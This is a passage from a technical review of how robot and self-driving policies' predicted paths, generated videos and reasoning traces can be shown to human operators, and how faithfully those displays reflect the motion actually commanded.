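$$\hat{s}^{\,t} = \frac{1}{D}\sum_{d=1}^{D}\frac{1}{v_d^{t}}\cdot\frac{1}{H-R}\sum_{i=1}^{H-R}\left|a^{t-1}_{R+i,\,d}-a^{t}_{i,\,d}\right|$$

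Here $R$ is the number of actions the robot runs before replanning, $a^{t-1}$ and $a^{t}$ are the old and new chunks, and $D=3$ for the three coordinates of the gripper's position. The divisor $v_d^t$ is the distance that the new chunk covers in coordinate $d$ during the overlap. Suppose the two chunks differ by 3 centimetres on average in one coordinate. That coordinate contributes 0.2 if the gripper moves 15 centimetres along it during the overlap, and 1 if it moves 3 centimetres. This scaling is useful because a mismatch that hardly matters in mid-air could knock over the cup during a grasp.

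In one successful run of $\pi_{0.5}$ on a block task, the unused parts of the chunks mostly overlapped the chunks that replaced them, but in a failed run on the same task, they were far apart. Some replanning is normal in good runs, so Seligmann and colleagues smooth the score over time, giving each new value a weight of 0.1. Starting from zero, one mismatch of size 1 raises the smoothed score to 0.1, while ten in a row raise it to about 0.65.

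They also checked how well the score separates failed runs from successful ones, using roughly 80 runs per policy and task. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the separation was 0.95 for $\pi_{0.5}$ on the block task but only 0.60 for the same policy on a cups task. For X-VLA, a smaller policy, it was 0.97 on the cups task. So the meaning of a jumping line varies a good deal with the policy.

Disagreement has been used as a warning since at least *Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies* (2024), which compares the whole spread of possible chunks before and after each replan and finds that the running total of the differences grows faster when the policy is failing. To test how early such a signal appears, Huang and colleagues used only the first quarter of each run. A detector that relied on overlap disagreement scored between 62 and 78 on a scale where 50 is chance, so disagreement is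 only a weak signal that early in a run. Their own detector, which also uses the size of the commands on the grounds that oversized corrections often precede a failure, scored between 70 and 83.

A screen that replaces each predicted path with the next loses this signal. If the old path stayed faintly visible for a moment, the operator could see the path jumping about. That would help on the few runs where somebody ought to step in, since the path would often be unsteady then.

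Neither score gives the distance in centimetres between a point drawn on the screen and the gripper's actual position half a second later, because Seligmann and colleagues divide by the gripper's travel and Huang and colleagues average squared differences across all command channels. A team could compute this distance from its own robot's logs by saving each chunk with its start time and comparing every predicted position with the one the joint sensors later measured. It could then use the average gap for each tenth of a second ahead to decide where to stop drawing the path.

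### Tying each chunk to the last

Some methods make successive chunks agree, mainly to stop the robot from jerking. Black and colleagues illustrate the problem with an arm that is running a chunk that passes above an obstacle. The policy starts computing a new chunk, which arrives seven control steps later and passes below the obstacle. If the robot switches at once, the arm lurches. If the robot averages the two chunks, the resulting actions are poor and follow neither route. An operator watching the predicted path would see it jump without warning from above the obstacle to below it.

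Stopping the robot while it computes avoids some of these problems, but *Real-Time Robot Execution with Masked Action Chunking* (2026) points out that successive chunks can still fail to join up. In *ChunkFlow*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) argue that blending two mismatched chunks while the robot runs only reweights them, and they train the policy to produce smaller mismatches.

Black and colleagues' method, real-time chunking, needs no retraining. The policy computes the next chunk while the robot still runs the current one. Some actions of the old chunk will certainly have run by the time the new chunk is ready, and the method freezes those. It then pulls the rest of the new chunk towards the old one as the noise turns into motion. The strength of the pull on action $i$ is

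$$W_i = \begin{cases} 1 & i < d \\ c_i\,\dfrac{e^{c_i}-1}{e-1} & d \le i < H-s \\ 0 & i \ge H-s \end{cases} \qquad c_i = \frac{H-s-i}{H-s-d+1}$$

where $d$ is the number of control steps that the computation takes and $s$ is the number of actions that the robot runs between calls. In the team's tests with $\pi_{0.5}$, $d$ started at about 6 and each step lasted 20 milliseconds. Take $s = 25$ as an example. Actions 0 to 5 are frozen, action 6 gets a weight of about 0.88, action 15 gets 0.19, and action 24 gets almost nothing. So when the policy starts computing, the operator can count on the next 120 milliseconds of the line, and anything more than about 300 milliseconds ahead is nearly free to change.

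*Action-Prior Denoising for Smooth Real-Time Chunking* (2026) similarly divides a chunk into a committed prefix, a soft window and a free tail. A display could easily draw these as solid, fading and dotted stretches of a line, from only the numbers that the chunking method already uses.

Black and colleagues ran 480 episodes of six physical tasks, such as lighting a candle with a match, to test whether the method made the robot faster and more reliable. The method worked just as well when they added 100 or 200 milliseconds of delay. At those delays, a rival method that averaged successive chunks made the arms shake so badly that the robot's protective stop was triggered. The scores cover speed and task progress and don't directly measure how well an operator could have predicted the motion, although a line with fewer sudden switches should be easier to follow.

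Tying chunks together probably weakens the warning described above. If the method pulls each chunk towards the previous one, the two will overlap more closely, including in some runs where the policy is going wrong. *Learning Native Continuation for Action Chunking Flow Policies* (2026) describes an alternative, bidirectional decoding, which samples several chunks and keeps one that continues the old motion. It would have the same drawback for operators unless the display also showed the rejected chunks.

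### What the line leaves out

A predicted path can be accurate without showing the operator what the robot intends. If the path stops in mid-air between the cup and the vase, the robot could be reaching for either, and the path would look the same whether the policy is avoiding the vase or has never detected it.

Predicted paths are easier to interpret in context. Yu and colleagues asked four AI judges whether the paths of the driving model Alpamayo 1.5 matched the manoeuvres in its text. From raw coordinates, an ordinary bend in the road can look like a lane change. The judges' F1 scores, which combine missed mismatches and false alarms and reach 1 for a perfect judge, were between 0.56 and 0.62 with raw coordinates and between 0.65 and 0.82 when the path was measured against the lane it best followed. A human operator would probably also find a path easier to read with the lanes, or the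 shelf, drawn underneath it.

Showing a longer predicted path also helps. In an experiment described below, a robot was told to pick up "the bowl" when there was a clean bowl and a dirty bowl in front of it. Its policy predicted a path all the way to one of them, so anyone watching could see which bowl it was about to take. A one-second action chunk might have ended before it was clear which bowl the robot was moving toward.

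### A path on the side

Paths that reach the end of a task usually come from a separate output, trained on recordings of where the gripper went. *MolmoAct* (Lee, Duan and colleagues, 2025) cites three earlier systems, RT-Trajectory (2023), TraceVLA (2024) and HAMSTER (2025), as evidence that this technique helps a policy to learn. How useful the path is to an operator depends on how engineers connect it to the robot's motion.

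The loosest connection is a side output, where one part of the network draws the path, another computes the motion, and both read the same internal features. MolmoAct2 contains something close to this. During training, its language model learns to write out the next second of motion as tokens, while a separate action expert learns to produce the same second as continuous numbers. The expert reads the language model's features for the images and the instruction, but not for the motion tokens, which would let it copy the answer. If somebody decoded those tokens on the robot and drew them as a path, that path would play no part in producing the motion.

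The language model's path and the expert's motion would mostly agree, since both parts learned from the same demonstrations. They could differ when the demonstrations allow more than one path. For example, the language model might write a path to the left of the vase while the expert, starting from its own random noise, goes right. They could also differ in unfamiliar scenes, because neither part receives the other's output and each may go wrong in its own way. One stage of MolmoAct2's training doesn't use the expert's errors to update the language model, so only the shared features and demonstrations keep the two consistent.

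Editing a side path cannot change the robot's motion, so the path is never causally faithful, and an intervention test on it is almost pointless. The path can still be consistent with the action chunk. An engineer can check this on every call by comparing the first second of the path with the chunk, and grey out the path when they differ. For that first second, though, the screen might as well draw the chunk. A side path is mainly useful beyond the end of the chunk, where it can't be checked until the robot gets there.

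### A path that the action head reads

MolmoAct has a tighter connection. Given a camera image $I$ and an instruction $T$, it first writes 100 tokens that describe the depth of the scene, $\mathbf{d}$. It then writes a path $\tau$ for the gripper, and finally the action $\mathbf{a}$. Each part can depend on everything before it:

$$p(\mathbf{d}, \tau, \mathbf{a} \mid I, T) = p(\mathbf{d} \mid I, T)\; p(\tau \mid I, T, \mathbf{d})\; p(\mathbf{a} \mid I, T, \mathbf{d}, \tau)$$

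The model outputs a single action step, so the path is its only forecast. The path has up to five points. The first marks the gripper's current position in the image, and the others mark where it should be at evenly spaced moments until the end of the task. This shows an operator the rest of the task, while an action chunk would show one second of it.

However, five points can't describe a path in much detail. If 20 seconds of the task remain, the points are five seconds apart and joined by straight lines. A quick detour round the vase could fall between two points, and the screen would show the line going straight through the vase. The points also mark positions in the camera image, without height. Depending on the camera angle, a gripper passing safely over the vase and one about to hit it could have the same line. With either problem, the line could be correct by the model's own standard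 and still mislead an operator about a collision.

The other danger is that the action does not depend on the path, because the image $I$ also appears in the last factor of the equation. A reasoning VLA's action can fail to depend on its text in the same way. An intervention test would swap $\tau$ for a different path before the model writes its action, to see whether the action changes.

Lee and colleagues report a steering experiment that resembles this test but differs in an important way. Their robot had learned from 100 demonstrations to pick up a clean bowl or a dirty one. The experimenters gave it an ambiguous instruction, the model predicted a path to one bowl, and a person then sketched a path to the other. The robot followed the sketch with a 75% success rate over 15 trials, beating typed language corrections by a margin of 33%. That rate seems to include partial credit, since 75%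 of 15 is 11.25 and the team scored trials by how far the task progressed.

However, the sketch did not replace the model's own path. The software drew it onto the camera image, and the model then computed its action from the marked image and the instruction:

$$p(\mathbf{a} \mid I^{+}, T), \qquad I^{+} = I \oplus \tau_{\text{user}}$$

The $\oplus$ means that the line is part of the image. Examples that supply a path as input made up 38.7% of MolmoAct's pre-training mixture. So the experiment shows that the robot follows a line that a person draws on its camera image, at least for bowls. It doesn't show whether the robot follows the line that the model itself generates, which is the one the operator sees. Following a person's line is still useful, because an operator who sees the robot heading for the wrong bowl can correct it by drawing a line.

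People also compared MolmoAct's own paths with those from HAMSTER and two general-purpose models for 87 written instructions, and in more than 1,000 votes they preferred MolmoAct's. The pictures came from the internet, so no robot carried out the motions. The votes show that the paths look right for the instruction, which Jacovi and Goldberg call plausibility and distinguish from faithfulness.

MolmoAct2, the successor to MolmoAct, no longer predicts a path. Fang and colleagues say that earlier reasoning policies, including MolmoAct, are too slow for real-time control because they generate hundreds of tokens before each action. The reasoning version of MolmoAct2 generates only a coarse depth map, a grid of 10 by 10 cells, and updates only the cells where the image has changed. An operator could use the map to check whether the model has detected that the vase sticks up from the table, but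 not to see where the arm is going. A learned gate controls how much the action expert uses the depth tokens, and it starts fine-tuning at about 2% of full strength. If training leaves it near that level, the map has little influence on the motion.

In *ACoT-VLA*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues express the predicted path as robot commands. They extend $\pi_{0.5}$ with a small network that produces a reference trajectory, a rough version of the coming actions. The main action head takes this reference as input and computes the final chunk. Because both are sequences of commands, a program can draw them in the same way and measure the distance between them directly.

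During training, the head receives reference trajectories taken from the demonstrations, which are always correct. On the robot, it receives whatever the small network produces. The head probably learns to rely on its references, which should make the drawn path a more accurate guide to the robot's motion. But because it never trains on bad references, it may follow one into a collision. The drawn path would at least have shown the operator that collision in advance.

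The drawing would be false if the head departed from the reference, which the design allows. A second added network extracts hints about motion from the language model's internal features, without ever forming a path, and the head blends these hints with the reference. If the hints favour the right of the vase and the reference goes left, we can't tell from the architecture which the head will follow. ACoT-VLA succeeds on 98.5% of LIBERO tasks, compared with 96.9% for $\pi_{0.5}$, but it could do so whether or not its head follows the reference. Here too, only an intervention test on the reference would show whether the head follows it.

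### A path that a controller tracks

A predicted path is tied most closely to the robot's motion when it goes to a separate controller that has no other plan. HAMSTER comes close to this. A large vision-language model draws a two-dimensional path for the gripper, and a smaller policy carries it out. Lee and colleagues note that the smaller policy has learned only a fixed set of tasks. An operator could therefore see a good path to an unfamiliar object and then watch the arm fail to follow it. The smaller policy is also a learned network, so whether its actions depend on the path is again an open question.

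Alpamayo 1.5 outputs a trajectory as its last step. If the car's controller only tracks the points in that trajectory, a line drawn from them on the dashboard shows the car's plan, much as MoveIt's line shows a robot arm's plan. The car can still deviate from the line if a tyre slips or the brakes respond late, but so can a conventional self-driving car that displays its trajectory.

Replanning makes a bigger difference. The model computes a new trajectory at every planning step, and its predecessor took 99 milliseconds per decision in road tests. At ten decisions a second, the car would follow each 6.4-second trajectory for about a tenth of a second before a new one replaced it. By the time the car reached the end of the original trajectory, the model would have recomputed that stretch of road about 64 times, each time from new images and with a new random draw.

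## Showing an imagined future: video generated by the policy

A predicted path shows where the gripper will go but not what will happen to the cup. The video that a world-action model (WAM) predicts could show that too. Just before the arm moves, a screen could play about a second of generated frames in which the fingers close on the cup and lift it off the table. In Chen and colleagues' transparency model, this predicted outcome would be level 3 information, and most people could understand it without training.

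Operators could also believe the generated video too easily, because it looks like a recording. The future it shows may not happen, the robot's motion may not depend on the video, or the video may show a different motion from the one the robot is commanded to make. How likely these problems are depends partly on how the network produces the video.

### How one network produces video and motion

DreamZero is a 14-billion-parameter WAM from NVIDIA. Ye, Ge and colleagues (2026, *World Action Models are Zero-shot Policies*) took a video generator pretrained on web video and trained it on about 500 hours of recordings of people steering a two-armed robot by remote control.

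At each call, an encoder compresses the camera images into latents, which are much smaller blocks of numbers. The network takes these latents, the instruction, the robot's joint positions and two blocks of random noise. Using flow matching, as in ScaleVLA's action head, it turns one noise block into the latents of the coming frames and the other into the coming commands. Training mixes the real future frames and the real commands with noise in the same proportion, so the network removes noise from both at the same rate. At each step, it refines both in a single pass and can use the unfinished video when updating the commands.

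On the robot, four refinement steps take about 350 milliseconds. They produce 48 commands, which cover 1.6 seconds, and latents for eight video frames over the same period. When new camera images arrive, the program puts them into the network's memory in place of the predicted frames and discards the predicted latents. To show an operator the video, engineers would have to add a step that decodes the latents into images before the program discards them.

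Ye and colleagues describe the joint generation as a product of two factors. Writing $v$ for the coming frames, $a$ for the commands, $o$ for what the robot has observed and $\ell$ for the instruction, it is roughly

$$p(v, a \mid o, \ell) = p(v \mid o, \ell)\; p(a \mid o, v)$$

This equation suggests a network that first pictures the future and then works out the motion that leads there. Engineers call a model that infers motion from before and after images an inverse dynamics model. But a joint probability can be split in either order, so the product $p(a \mid o, \ell)\,p(v \mid o, \ell, a)$, a choice of motion followed by an illustration of it, describes the same outputs. The equation does assume that the instruction affects the motion only through the video, because it leaves the instruction out of the last factor. Nothing in the design enforces this, since the network receives the instruction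 while it refines the commands.

### Which output can influence which

In *What Matters in Designing World Action Models*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026) built six versions of one policy that differ in which outputs can use information from which others. For a display that shows operators what the policy intends to do, the six versions reduce to four cases.

| Wiring | How it works | Can a change to the video change the motion? |
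|---|---|---|
| Video first | The network generates frames, then derives commands from them | Yes, though the commands may lean on the current image instead |
| Together | Video and commands influence each other as both take shape | Possibly, and only an intervention test can tell |
| Actions first | The network chooses commands, then generates frames that should follow from them | No, but a change to the motion should change the video |
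| No link | Video and commands each come from the current images | No |

In the video-first design, which Zhang and colleagues call "imagine-then-execute", mistakes in the frames can carry over into the motion. This helps an operator, because the screen would show the mistake before the arm made it. The no-link row includes policies such as Fast-WAM that use video prediction in training but skip it when the robot runs.

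Researchers sometimes disagree about which row a policy belongs in. Tang and colleagues classify DreamZero as generating video and commands together, while *Is the Future Compatible?* (Ruan, Hsiao and colleagues, 2026) calls it a hybrid that relies implicitly on inverse dynamics when it runs.

Making these policies faster makes their video harder to show. In *Long-WAM* (2026), the video part of the network stops denoising while its latents are still 90% noise. The action part reads those noisy latents, and the policy never decodes them into pictures. Flash, a faster version of DreamZero, cuts the refinement steps from four to one and the computing time to about 150 milliseconds. Ye and colleagues trained it to produce clean commands from video that is mostly noise. On a table-clearing task, it made 74% progress on average, compared with 83% for the four-step version.

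An engineer could finish generating the video for display after the policy had computed its commands. But any detail added in those last steps, such as the exact gap between the cup and the vase, would not have affected the choice of motion.

### Is the video accurate?

In their work on GreenWAM, Sidorov and colleagues decoded the frames that the policy had predicted and compared them with the frames the camera recorded once the arm had executed the chunk of actions. They did this at every replanning step on the 50 simulated RoboTwin tasks, in both clean and randomized scenes. The clean scenes resembled the 50 demonstrations per task that the policy had trained on, while the randomized scenes had backgrounds, clutter, lighting and table heights that were new to it.

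In clean scenes, the video was good. In successful runs, the predictions were a median of 9.6 decibels better than simply repeating the last camera frame, which means they had roughly a ninth of the squared error. The team also scored each run with LPIPS, which measures how different two images look, with 0 meaning identical. Clean runs succeeded 86% to 96% of the time at every level of LPIPS error except the highest, which covered only 6% of runs.

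In randomized scenes, runs with the smallest video error (below 0.03) succeeded 85% of the time. Runs with the largest error (above 0.07), about a third of the total, succeeded 27% of the time. Failing runs might be harder to predict, in which case the error would be a symptom of failure and no use as a warning. To check this, Sidorov and colleagues looked only at the first 100 steps, about six seconds. Randomized runs with accurate video in that period still succeeded twice as often as runs with poor video.

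In 19 of 20 randomly drawn failures from the clean setting, the video had correctly shown what would happen, including the outcome. These outcomes included a block that the gripper never released, blocks stacked in the wrong order, and an object that fell beside its target. In 13 of 20 randomly drawn failures from the randomized setting, the policy had misperceived the changed scene. The samples are small, so these results are compatible with true shares of about 75% or more for the clean failures and about 41% to 85% for the randomized ones.

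The 13 misperceptions combine two cases that would look very different to an operator. In some, the video did not match what then happened. In others, the policy grasped a distractor, and the video correctly showed it doing so. If the operator asked for the cup and the video showed the fingers closing on a mug beside it, the operator could see the mistake coming and stop the robot.

Ye and colleagues reach a different conclusion about DreamZero. They attribute most of its failures to the video and write that "the policy faithfully executes whatever trajectory the video predicts". "Faithfully" means that the arm's motion matches the video, which doesn't establish that the video caused the motion. They give no count of failures, and they tested mainly in places and with objects that the robot had not trained on. Sidorov and colleagues conclude that DreamZero's pattern holds for unfamiliar scenes,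 but that in familiar ones their own policy predicts correctly and chooses the wrong actions.

### How much warning an accurate video gives

A correct prediction of a failure is useful only if it arrives in time. GreenWAM's chunks on RoboTwin last about a second, so an operator would see the block fall beside its target at most a second before it fell. Computing the prediction takes part of that second. Sidorov and colleagues got a version of the policy to run in 135 milliseconds on a desktop graphics card, and a simplified version in 35, not counting the time to decode and display the frames. DreamZero's chunks last 1.6 seconds, which gives the operator a little more time.

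The operator also has to recognise the failure. When blocks end up in the wrong order, the error began several chunks earlier, when the video showed the gripper picking up a block at the wrong moment. The video was accurate, but an operator would have noticed the error only by remembering the order in the instruction.

An old prediction can still be useful once its second has passed. Software could compare each predicted frame with the camera image that followed and warn the operator when the two keep diverging. Ruan and colleagues tested how well such a comparison separates good runs from bad. They score each prediction as

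$$c_t = \exp\!\big(-\alpha\, d(o_{t+\Delta},\, \hat{o}_{t+\Delta})\big)$$

where $\hat{o}_{t+\Delta}$ is the predicted observation, $o_{t+\Delta}$ is the real one after the robot has acted, $d$ is the squared difference between their latents, and $\alpha$ is 0.1. A perfect prediction scores 1. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the average score over a run separated successes from failures at 0.77 for one WAM, Cosmos-Policy, and at 0.88 for another, LingBot-VA.

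These figures exclude tasks on which the relationship is reversed, such as turning on a sink tap. On those tasks, failed runs scored higher than successful ones because the robot had stalled. When nothing moves, a network can predict the next frame almost perfectly by repeating the current one. Ruan and colleagues call this background collapse. A warning light based on this score would stay green if the arm froze, though an operator would probably notice the frozen arm anyway. Subtracting the error from repeating the current frame, as the GreenWAM comparison does, should remove some of the effect.

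### Does the motion depend on the video?

Tang and colleagues tested two of their policies that can use the generated video when computing commands. They altered the video, which consisted of an earlier and a later block of future latents, in two ways. One intervention mixed noise into both blocks, up to half of the content, while keeping each channel's average and spread the same. The other swapped the blocks, so that the later moment came first. Neither changed the image of the present.

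| Intervention at full strength | Change in the actions | Drop in success |
|---|---|---|
| Noise in the content, familiar or shifted conditions | under 1% | no substantial drop |
| Order reversed, familiar conditions | 2.3% to 2.4% | 6 to 11 points |
| Order reversed, shifted conditions | 12.8% to 14.4% | 24 to 32 points |

The familiar conditions came from RoboCasa-GR1, a set of simulated tasks for a two-handed humanoid. The shifted conditions came from LIBERO-Plus, which alters the camera angle, lighting, object layout and other features of the LIBERO tasks. The commands therefore depend on the generated video, mostly on the order of events in it, and far more in shifted conditions than in familiar ones.

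Suppose the video shows the gripper taking the cup by its handle and passing two centimetres to the left of the vase. These results suggest that the arm would have moved almost the same way if noise had blurred both details. The operator can therefore trust the sequence (reach, grasp, carry) more than the handle or the two centimetres. The details may well turn out right, because the video and the commands come from the same images and the same training. But the motion doesn't seem to depend on them, so the operator has less reason to expect the arm to match them when the scene is unusual.

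This result doesn't show that the video's content is irrelevant. Policies that refine video and commands together are trained on noisy video, so they should tolerate added noise better than other kinds of damage. Half the content also survived, which may be enough to distinguish left from right. A more telling test would replace a video of the gripper passing left of the vase with a clean one of it passing right, and check which way the arm went. The published figures report only how much the actions changed. A reversed video might make the arm run its task backwards or simply disrupt its control, and either could explain the drop in success.

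Tang and colleagues add that their models were of moderate size and that larger ones may behave differently. Other work offers some evidence that the finished picture matters little to the policy's success. *CTRLWAM* (Peng, Ding and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which a policy read its video model after only the first of four refinement steps. The policy succeeded on 97.7% of LIBERO tasks, compared with 98.4% after all four steps.

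The video's influence also changes during a task. Zhu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Use Imagination*, ran 500 trials on a physical robot across five long tasks, such as handing over a plate and packing objects. They compared a WAM with a version that generated commands without access to the predicted future. That version had a larger share of its failures early, while the robot was searching for an object or approaching it, whereas the WAM had a larger share during grasping and placing. These are shares of failures, so they don't give the success rate at each stage.

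Disturbing different parts of the predicted future supported the same conclusion. The policy was more sensitive to changes in the middle and far parts of the prediction while the arm was travelling, and to changes in the nearest part during contact. An operator could therefore reasonably use the end of the video to judge where an arm is heading. The last frames become a weaker guide once the fingers reach the cup, which is also when the cup may tip over.

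### Do the video and the motion agree?

*EVO-WAM* (2026) describes a clear case in which the generated video did not match the commands paired with it. The task was to put a blue stapler on a scale. By the 120th action, the video showed the stapler on the scale. When the researchers replayed the commands in a simulator, the gripper moved towards the scale but left the stapler on the table. A check based only on the video accepted the placement.

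To find out how common this is, Qiao, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Achieve What You Imagined*, followed one WAM through its training on four tasks for a UR5 robot arm. At four points in training, they sampled 100 pairs of runs. In one run of each pair, the WAM kept generating video from its own previous frames. In the other, a separate world model called Ctrl-World predicted what the WAM's commands would do. They then used an image classifier to check whether each run's final frame showed a finished task.

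During training, the share of imagined videos that ended in success rose from 18% to 50%. When Ctrl-World predicted the results of the commands, the success rate stayed between 6% and 13%, and the final gap was 41 points. The WAM learned what a closed laptop looks like long before it could produce commands that Ctrl-World predicted would close one.

Both scores come from models, though, and results from the physical robot suggest that the lower one underestimated the policy's success rate. After this training, the policy succeeded in 43.4% of real trials, averaged over the four tasks, which is close to the 50% in the videos and far above the 6% to 13% that Ctrl-World predicted. That average may not cover the same mix of tasks as the sampled pairs, and it includes a duck-placing task on which the policy succeeded 95% of the time. Even so, the 41-point gap probably overstates how often the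 videos were wrong.

GreenWAM's videos predicted failures well while those of Qiao and colleagues drifted towards success, probably in part because GreenWAM started each prediction from a fresh camera image and looked one second ahead. Qiao and colleagues let the video continue from its own frames for the whole task. A network trained on successful demonstrations is likely to generate a long video that ends in success, and no new camera image corrects it along the way. GreenWAM's training also included a small share of examples in which the network had to predict video from given commands, which may have helped its videos match the robot's motion. If the first explanation is right, a longer imagined video would give an operator more warning but a less accurate forecast.

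Qiao and colleagues used the disagreement to improve the policy. They rewarded the commands for leading, according to Ctrl-World, to the future that the WAM's own video showed. The reward for one chunk is

$$r^{\text{traj}} = -\frac{1}{H}\sum_{t=1}^{H} D\big(V_t,\, W_t\big)$$

where $V_t$ is a frame of the imagined video, $W_t$ is the frame that Ctrl-World predicts from the commands at the same moment, and $D$ is the average squared difference between their pixels. A second reward compared the last predicted frame with a picture of the finished task. Training changed only the part of the network that produces actions, and the video part stayed frozen, so the policy could raise its reward only by moving differently.

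The success rate on the physical robot rose from 43.4% to 75.1%, with about 230 trials per policy. All four tasks improved, and success at closing the laptop rose from 22% to 68%. By the team's own measure, the gap between imagined and actual success also narrowed. The videos must have contained a usable plan that the commands were failing to carry out. Before this repair, an operator could have watched a video of the laptop being closed and then seen the robot fail to close it.

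### A safe video with an unsafe action

Disagreement between the video and the actions is more dangerous when the video shows something safe. Peng and colleagues illustrate this with a schematic in which the generated video shows a car passing an obstacle, but the trajectory the car will follow deviates slightly and hits it. The schematic does not depict a recorded accident, but the paper describes a mechanism that could cause one. Ordinary training adds noise to the recorded video and the recorded actions separately. Noisy steering commands would take the car on a different route, with a different view through the windscreen, but the noisy video still shows the original route. The network therefore never trains on video of what the altered commands would produce.

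CtrlWAM is their remedy. A simulator drives the altered commands, renders what the camera would then capture, and supplies that video as the training partner. The network also keeps the video noisier than the actions during refinement, so that the picture doesn't settle on a route while the trajectory is still changing. If $\sigma_a$ is the noise level of the actions, the video gets

$$\sigma_v = \frac{\varsigma\,\sigma_a}{1 + (\varsigma - 1)\,\sigma_a}$$

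With $\varsigma = 5$, actions that are half noise go with video that is 83% noise.

To measure the disagreement, Peng and colleagues trained an inverse dynamics model to estimate the car's route from a generated video, then compared that route with the one the policy had output alongside the video. Over 6.4 seconds, the two routes were 6.2 metres apart on average in an unmodified general-purpose model, Cosmos 3-Nano. Ordinary fine-tuning on driving data reduced the gap to 0.54 metres, and CtrlWAM reduced it further, to 0.51 metres.

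Most of the improvement therefore came from ordinary training, and a discrepancy of half a metre remains. Some of it must come from error in the model that estimates the route from the video. Half a metre hardly matters on an open road, but it could be all the space between a car and a parked van.

A display could run this kind of check live. *Seeing Through the Illusion* (2026) uses an inverse dynamics model to infer the motion in each candidate video and score how well that motion matches the candidate's commands, including whether the gripper opens or closes. The display could grey out the video whenever the score fell too low. In the stapler case, a check of this kind rejected the video that had looked successful. The paper acknowledges that a video and its commands can agree perfectly on a future that doesn't happen. If the policy fails to detect a glass vase, for example, both will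 pass through the place where it stands.

### Generating the picture from the chosen motion

Engineers could reverse the order. The policy would choose its action chunk first, and a world model would then predict the resulting video from that exact chunk and the current camera images. The video would therefore show a successful grasp only if the world model predicted one from those commands, not merely because the policy tends to generate successful grasps.

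A single network can generate both the robot's commands and a video of their predicted result. *Can World and Action Modeling Benefit Each Other under Unified Causal Training?* (2026) describes a model with two modes. One turns noise into commands. The other takes a finished chunk of commands as a fixed input and turns noise into video. GreenWAM's underlying world model also has a mode that predicts video from given commands.

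Like a path drawn as a side output, a picture generated this way is not causally faithful, and it gives no reason for the motion. But the display would be more useful if the world model detected objects that the policy misses, even though the same advantage made the narrated robot's caption misleading. If the commands would send the arm straight into the glass vase, a world model that detects the vase should show the arm hitting it.

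That depends on the world model following the commands it receives, and current ones do so imperfectly. Sidorov and colleagues took recordings from several robots and multiplied the recorded movement by 0, 0.5, 1 and 1.5 before having a world model generate video from it. The amount of motion in the video grew with the command on every robot. But at 0, the video still contained up to a fifth of the motion generated for the unscaled movement, and at 1.5 it contained only about a quarter more.

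In one illustrated example, a humanoid moves a piece of bread to a plate. In the generated video, the bread stays on the table when no movement is commanded, but it reaches the plate with either half or all of the movement. Half the movement would probably leave the bread short of the plate, so the model seems to have finished the familiar task anyway. An operator would then see a video of success for a motion that fails.

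*Do Robotic World Models Really Follow Actions?* (2026) describes the same tendency. It summarises a benchmark, MiraBench, in which believable predictions sometimes did not reflect changes that should have caused a failure, or were too optimistic. In driving, Peng and colleagues gave CtrlWAM the commands from recorded drives and measured how far the route in the resulting video strayed from them. The average deviation was 0.98 metres, and it grew as they altered the commands more. So fixing the motion in advance didn't guarantee that the video would match it.

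The physics can go wrong even when the arm in the video moves correctly. *OneWorld* (2026) starts from the observation that current models don't keep physical properties consistent across different futures of one scene. A cup might be heavy in the video of one chunk and light in the next. *A Plausible Future Is Not a Causal Future* (2026) changed the physical situation at the start of a scene and tested whether nine image-to-video models could generate the new future. The models rarely produced the right change, and some pairs of videos evolved almost identically when they should have differed. These models generate video from an image without any robot commands, but world models for robots often build on the same kind of generator.

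A world model's predictions can also become less reliable as the policy changes. During the repair described above, Ctrl-World's estimate of success rose quickly, peaked after about ten updates and then fell. Qiao and colleagues suspect that the improved policy had begun to make motions that the frozen world model could not predict well. A team that retrained its policy but kept the old display might have the same problem.

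Feeding the chosen chunk into the world model doesn't extend the warning either, since the chunk still lasts about a second and the world model can't start until the policy has chosen it. To look further ahead, engineers could alternate the two, with the policy choosing each new chunk from the images the world model predicted for the last one. *Learning What Actions Change* (2026) describes this loop as a way to evaluate policies and points out that an error in one predicted image can alter both the apparent outcome and the next actions. After several rounds, the screen might show an arm reacting to a cup that had slipped only in the video.

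## Reasoning traces: whether they fit the scene and the motion

A generated video can show the cup reaching the shelf, but not why the arm swings wide on the way. A reasoning trace can give a reason in words, such as "going left around the vase". An operator can then check whether there is a vase on the table and whether the arm goes left around it. Researchers have made both kinds of check on traces from real policies, mostly policies that drive cars.

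### What a trace contains

In manipulation, a trace mostly tracks progress through a task. Wu and colleagues trained their policy to write out all the steps of the task, the steps already completed and the next step. When told to put the alphabet soup and the butter in a basket, the policy writes the next step as "Now I need to pick up the soup". It then outputs arm commands until it generates a marker that switches it back to writing, so one caption may stay on the screen through many action chunks.

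Driving traces are shorter and explain a single manoeuvre. Alpamayo 1.5 generated "Nudge left due to the trash bin encroaching into our lane" in one of the simulated drives that Yu and colleagues collected. The model generates a new trace with every plan, and this takes most of the computing time. In *Alpamayo-R1*, a 40-token trace accounts for 70 of the 99 milliseconds per decision. At ten plans a second, nobody could read every trace, so a display would have to keep one on screen for a second or two while the plan changed.

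### Who writes the training text

Policies learn to write traces from recorded demonstrations labeled with text, which usually wasn't written by the person who steered the robot. Wu and colleagues sent videos of their demonstrations to Gemini, Google's multimodal model. They told it to list the steps from the task goal alone, without examining the video, and then to find when each step ended in the video. They checked the results by hand. "Now I need to pick up the soup" therefore reflects how Gemini divided up the task, matched afterward to the movements of a robot that someone else steered.

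Training teaches the policy to reproduce both the text and the movements. For one segment of a demonstration, it minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = -\lambda_{\text{text}}\log \pi(z \mid o_t, z_{\text{last}}, g)\; -\; \lambda_{\text{act}}\sum_{t'=t}^{t+H}\log \pi(a_{t'} \mid o_{t'}, z, g)$$

where $g$ is the instruction, $z$ is Gemini's text for the segment, $z_{\text{last}}$ is the text for the segment before, and $a$ is the recorded motion. Wu and colleagues set both weights to 0.5. The first term is small when the policy would write Gemini's sentence, and the second is small when it would move as the person did. No term compares the sentence that the policy writes for itself with the motion that it then makes.

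Foutter and colleagues also used Gemini, and in their case it saw the manoeuvre before writing the reasons. For each driving scene, it received a camera frame with the car's path over the next six seconds drawn as a red line, an overhead plot of the same path and a chart of the car's speed. The prompt told it to justify the manoeuvre from the scene and the objective, without mentioning the line, the plot or the chart. The text reads like a driver's reasoning before a manoeuvre, but Gemini wrote it to fit the one it had been shown. The people who wrote Kim and colleagues' explanations in 2018 were in much the same position.

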